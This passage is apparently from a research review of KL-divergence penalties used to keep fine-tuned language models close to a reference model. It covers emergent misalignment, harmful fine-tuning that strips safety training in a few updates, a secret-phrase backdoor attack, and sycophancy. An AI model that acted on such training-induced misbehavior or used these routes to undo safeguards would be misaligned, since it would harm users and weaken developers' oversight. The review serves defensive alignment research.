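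GRPO's advantage over SFT is limited evidence about the penalty, because all the GRPO runs used the same weak penalty (β = 0.005) and the SFT runs used learning rates two to four times as high. The informative test is a sweep in which the researchers added a reverse-KL penalty to SFT of two 3-billion-parameter models. They sorted 112 detailed measures by whether the score shifted, stayed within 5 points of the starting model's, or was too uncertain to classify.

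| β | Average change | Shifted | Equivalent | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 points | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 points | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 points | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The strongest penalty halved the average change, but it also reduced some of the improvements. The model's internal representations also changed less under stronger penalties. In one Qwen model, the distance between representations of requests it should refuse and requests it should answer was 87% of the original at β = 0.05 and 92% at higher values of β.

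Elcock and colleagues don't report task accuracy at each β, so we can't tell whether the penalty did better than training less would have. SFT made three passes over the math data and ten over the programming data, so it could have been stopped much earlier. Elcock and colleagues argue that early stopping is unlikely to be enough, because much of the drift appears by the time the model has learned the task. On math, for example, one Qwen model's score for following instructions had fallen 7.4 points by the first checkpoint and 11.8 by the end. Stopping at the first checkpoint would have avoided more than a third of that loss. But agreement with mistaken users got worse early and then partly recovered, so stopping early could have left it worse than full training did. Each run used a single random seed.

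### Narrow training that causes broad misbehavior

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested a KL penalty as a defense in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security, and computed the penalty on those same examples. They measured narrow misalignment as the share of harmful answers to new questions in the trained domain, and broad misalignment as the share on general questions. The narrow behavior represents whatever a customer wants the model to learn, so a good defense should leave it unchanged.

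| β | Medicine: broad | Medicine: narrow | Law: broad | Law: narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% | 23.5% | 22.1% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 6.6% | under 0.1% | 0.6% |

At β = 0.03, the penalty halved broad misalignment in the medical runs and left the narrow behavior intact. In the code runs, it cut broad misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5%, while narrow misalignment barely changed. At β = 0.1, it removed roughly 90% of the broad misalignment in medicine and law, but also 31% and 60% of the narrow behavior, respectively. The penalty is therefore somewhat selective, even when measured on the training prompts.

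An equal rate of narrow misalignment doesn't prove equal learning, since that rate may level off long before training ends. An earlier checkpoint of the unpenalized run might have shown the same narrow rate with less broad damage. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, offer some evidence against that possibility. They tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. But a penalized run probably ends with a higher training loss, so their comparison doesn't quite apply to it.

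There are other reasons for caution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once. Kaczér and colleagues report results from single runs, and they cite evidence that a little further training without the penalty brings the broad misalignment back.

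They also compared the penalty with other defenses. One steers the model toward an "evil" direction in its internal activations during training, so that training doesn't have to move the weights that way. Another mixes in ordinary question-and-answer examples, equal to 5% of the training data. They chose these examples either at random or by selecting answers that an aligned model predicts much better than misaligned models do, leaving out refusals. The table shows averages across the four domains.

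| Defense | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Random examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The penalty was best at keeping answers coherent, but no penalty strength separated narrow from broad misalignment as well as the selected examples did. At β = 0.03, narrow misalignment stayed at 34.4%, but broad misalignment was still 10.7%.

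### What the defense costs on harmless tasks

Kaczér and colleagues built a task called OpSwap to test whether a defense blocks learning that contradicts what a model already knows. The task consists of algebra problems in which the operators have changed meaning, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. On three versions with changed operators, ordinary SFT reached between 30% and 38% accuracy. With the penalty at β = 0.1, the model scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training.

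The penalty's nominal strength does not explain so complete a failure. Suppose the reference model gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the loss is the usual imitation loss plus 0.1 times the KL divergence at that token, minimizing it still gives the token a probability of about 90%, whichever direction of the KL is used. The code may have applied a stronger penalty than the nominal coefficient suggests, for example by summing the divergence over tokens while averaging the imitation loss, or training may have stalled before it got near the optimum.

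The penalty did not hurt learning on a more realistic task. When the model learned to answer questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, accuracy rose from zero to 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The answers are phrases from the passage, so the reference model probably already gave the right words a reasonable chance, whereas OpSwap requires the model to contradict answers to which it assigns high probability.

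In reinforcement learning on school math, a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty. With the penalty, it reached 87.7% at β = 0.1 and 78.3% at β = 0.3, but fell to 61.3% at β = 1.

### Measuring the penalty on examples of good behavior

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to give bad medical advice. They computed the KL penalty on about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers instead of on the training prompts, so it didn't directly oppose the medical training.

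Of the seven methods tested, the penalty and DPO on pairs of good and bad answers gave the best trade-offs between narrow learning and general alignment. Training longer with the penalty improved its trade-off further. This suggests that the penalty does more than slow learning, since longer training should otherwise have brought the broad misbehavior back. Every method still involved some trade-off.

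Simply adding the 300 examples to the training data didn't help, and it slightly lowered general alignment. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. This result fits what Marek and colleagues found with general text, where a KL penalty prevented forgetting but ordinary training on the same text did not. It fits less well with the experiments of Kaczér and colleagues, where random examples worked. The variety of the examples may explain the difference, since Azarbal and colleagues got better results when they mixed in a more diverse safety dataset.

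The examples also have to resemble the behavior that needs protecting. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and the model confirmed it. The model became better at math but also began to confirm wrong answers, including wrong claims about medicine and capital cities. Examples in which the model corrects users about capital cities didn't stop it from confirming wrong divisors; that took corrections about divisors. A KL penalty looked promising here too. The best result came from removing the part of each update that affected the good examples, though the results varied a lot across six random seeds.

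### Protecting the first few tokens

A penalty can also concentrate on the parts of a response that safety training changes most. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that these are mainly the first few tokens. A Llama 2 model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of dangerous requests, but to only 2.1% when they forced its response to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The KL divergence between the model with safety training and the one without it was also largest at the start of the response.

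This makes safety training easy to undo. Six updates on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% and changed the early tokens most.

Qi and colleagues therefore designed a version of SFT that learns more slowly from a token once the policy has made it more likely than it was under the reference model. If s is the ratio of the two probabilities, the token's usual gradient is multiplied by

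$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+s^{\beta_t}}$$

where β_t depends on the token's position. They used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token has become ten times as likely, the weight is 0.02 at β_t = 2 and 0.89 at β_t = 0.1. The weight never becomes negative, so it can slow a change but can't pull the policy back.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Warmup means using a very low learning rate for the first ten updates, and all the runs with a penalty used it too.

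| Training | Harmful answers after harmful data | Harmful answers after summarization | Summary score | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% | 25.5 | 25.5% |
| SFT | 88.9% | 23.4% | 51.7 | 41.7% |
| SFT with warmup | 89.4% | 3.8% | 51.9 | 41.6% |
| β_t = 0.1 for all tokens | 86.2% | 3.9% | 51.7 | 39.4% |
| β_t = 0.5 for all tokens | 7.2% | 3.5% | 49.8 | 34.8% |
| β_t = 2 for all tokens | 0.5% | 2.4% | 42.5 | 2.1% |
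| Stronger on early tokens | 4.6% | 3.2% | 50.1 | 37.4% |

With harmless data, warmup alone provided nearly all the protection. Without warmup, the early-token penalty resulted in a harmful-answer rate of 23.1% after fine-tuning on summarization, about the same as ordinary SFT. Every weight equals 1 when training starts, so the penalty does not restrain the first few updates, which did most of the damage.

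With harmful data, the penalty helped but warmup didn't. Concentrating the penalty on early tokens worked better for both safety and math than applying it uniformly at β_t = 0.5. In an attack that taught the model to give harmful answers after a secret phrase, the early-token penalty held the rate of harmful answers to 10.9%, compared with 24.3% for the uniform penalty. The model still scored about 4 points lower on math than it did with SFT.

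Protecting only the first five tokens depends on safety training being shallow, and that may be changing. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applied DPO in stages, which made the model resist unsafe text throughout the response. Between tokens 20 and 100, the resistance was 2.7 times as strong as with standard DPO. Protecting five tokens would cover only a small part of that resistance. In Qi and colleagues' test, a strong penalty on every token blocked most math learning.

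Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, choose tokens by identity instead of position. They compare a safety-trained model with its base version on harmful requests and pick the 50 tokens whose probability rose most, such as "I", "cannot" and "Such". Making these tokens more likely in the base model cut the success rate of harmful requests from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting 50 random tokens had almost no effect. During fine-tuning, a forward-KL penalty keeps the probabilities of the chosen tokens close to the reference model's wherever they might appear in a response.

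They also found that the reference model becomes unreliable partway through a harmful training example, because the harmful text already in its context lowers its probability of refusing. Their method therefore mixes in predictions that the reference model makes without the user's prompt. Across four models and three tasks, with up to 10% harmful data, harmful requests succeeded 6–9% of the time on one benchmark and 14–30% on another. Task accuracy was comparable to ordinary fine-tuning. But many of these tokens are common words, so the method might also make a model refuse harmless requests, which would be worth checking.

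### When the reference model has the fault

A reverse-KL penalty protects whatever the reference model does most consistently. Eliminating a behavior that the reference model shows 99% of the time requires a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, whether the behavior is refusing dangerous requests or flattering the user.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, work out what this does to a model that should reflect people's preferences. Suppose that the reward model is perfect, so that its scores reproduce how often people prefer answer A to answer B under the Bradley–Terry model. At β = 1, the closed-form optimum then gives

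$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\times\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}$$

The result matches people's preferences only if the reference model gives the two answers equal probability. If people prefer A by 70% to 30% but the reference model produces B 99% of the time, the trained model produces A only 2% of the time. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the reference model is so one-sided that the trained model stops producing one answer, regardless of people's preferences. They also show that the reference probabilities remain in the formula under other divergences of the same family.

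Weakening the penalty replaces this bias with a different one, because a smaller β raises the preference odds to a higher power, 1/β. At β = 0.1, the model in the example would choose A 98% of the time, even though 30% prefer B. A β of about 0.156 would match the 70% who prefer A, but the right value differs between questions.

Xiao and colleagues write that early stopping can reduce the bias but not remove it. That makes sense when a weak penalty exaggerates the majority view, but when the bias comes from the reference model, stopping early leaves the policy closer to that model.

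Their correction replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y), which rewards variety and doesn't involve the reference model. The optimal probabilities are then proportional to exp(r), so the odds between two answers match people's preferences exactly. This works badly for text, because there are far more meaningless strings than sensible ones and each would get some probability. The practical version uses the bonus only where the reference probability is above a threshold and keeps the KL penalty elsewhere.

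With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this reduced the mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 nats at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the mismatch fell less, from 1.53 to 1.33 nats, and responses became almost twice as long.

The threshold brings back part of the original problem, because an answer whose reference probability is below it still has its weight multiplied by that probability. In the example, A would stay at about 2% under any threshold between 1% and 99%. The correction helps most with answers that are already plausible under the reference model.

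The size of the bias in real models is also uncertain. Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model strongly favored one response in most pairs, but they suggest this may be because longer responses have lower total probability. Bias toward an opinion depends on the combined probability of all the ways to express it, so a model can assign very different probabilities to two particular texts without favoring the opinion in either one.

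Developers also don't always want a model to match a population's preferences. If 30% of people prefer a false answer, a developer would presumably want the model to give the true one every time.

### Does the penalty slow the removal of a fault?

The penalty should preserve faults mainly when they lower the reward little or not at all. Suppose the reference model flatters the user in 20% of its responses. If flattery lowers the reward by 1 point, the optimum at β = 0.04 removes it almost completely. If flattery lowers the reward by only 0.02 points, it remains in 13% of responses. If flattering and honest responses score the same, flattery stays at 20% however weak the penalty is. Training without a penalty would favor honest responses when the difference is 0.02 points, but might not remove flattery when the scores are equal.

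A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that trained a large model out of a known fault at several penalty strengths. The available evidence is less direct. In the small multiplication model studied by Li, Pandey and Chen, a strong penalty brought back wrong answers that unpenalized training had mostly removed. Elcock and colleagues saw the penalty undo improvements, and in OpSwap it kept the model using the operators' old meanings. Those meanings were correct before the rules changed, but a penalty would preserve a strongly learned mistake in the same way.

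In DPO the effect takes the form of premature satisfaction, and it may be common. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* found that the reference model favored the rejected response in about 45% of pairs in a chat dataset, even when that model had already gone through preference training. Its remedy, Hybrid-DPO, sets the offset to zero for those pairs and leaves the others unchanged:

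$$\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\quad\text{becomes}\quad\Delta_\theta-\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Suppose the preferred response is 3 nats less likely than the rejected one under the reference model, and still 1 nat less likely under the policy. At β = 1, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.12, and Hybrid-DPO gives it 0.73. The paper reports an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on chat benchmarks, but these measure general quality, so they don't show whether the method removes particular faults faster. Part of the 45% may reflect response length rather than bad judgment, because the log-probabilities are totals over whole responses.

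Developers can also change which model the penalty protects. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* argues that the field has overlooked this choice. If a developer corrects a known fault and then uses the corrected model as the reference, the penalty helps preserve the correction. Resetting the reference to the current model partway through training also helps preserve corrections made so far, but the penalty then stops protecting any safety habits the model has already lost.
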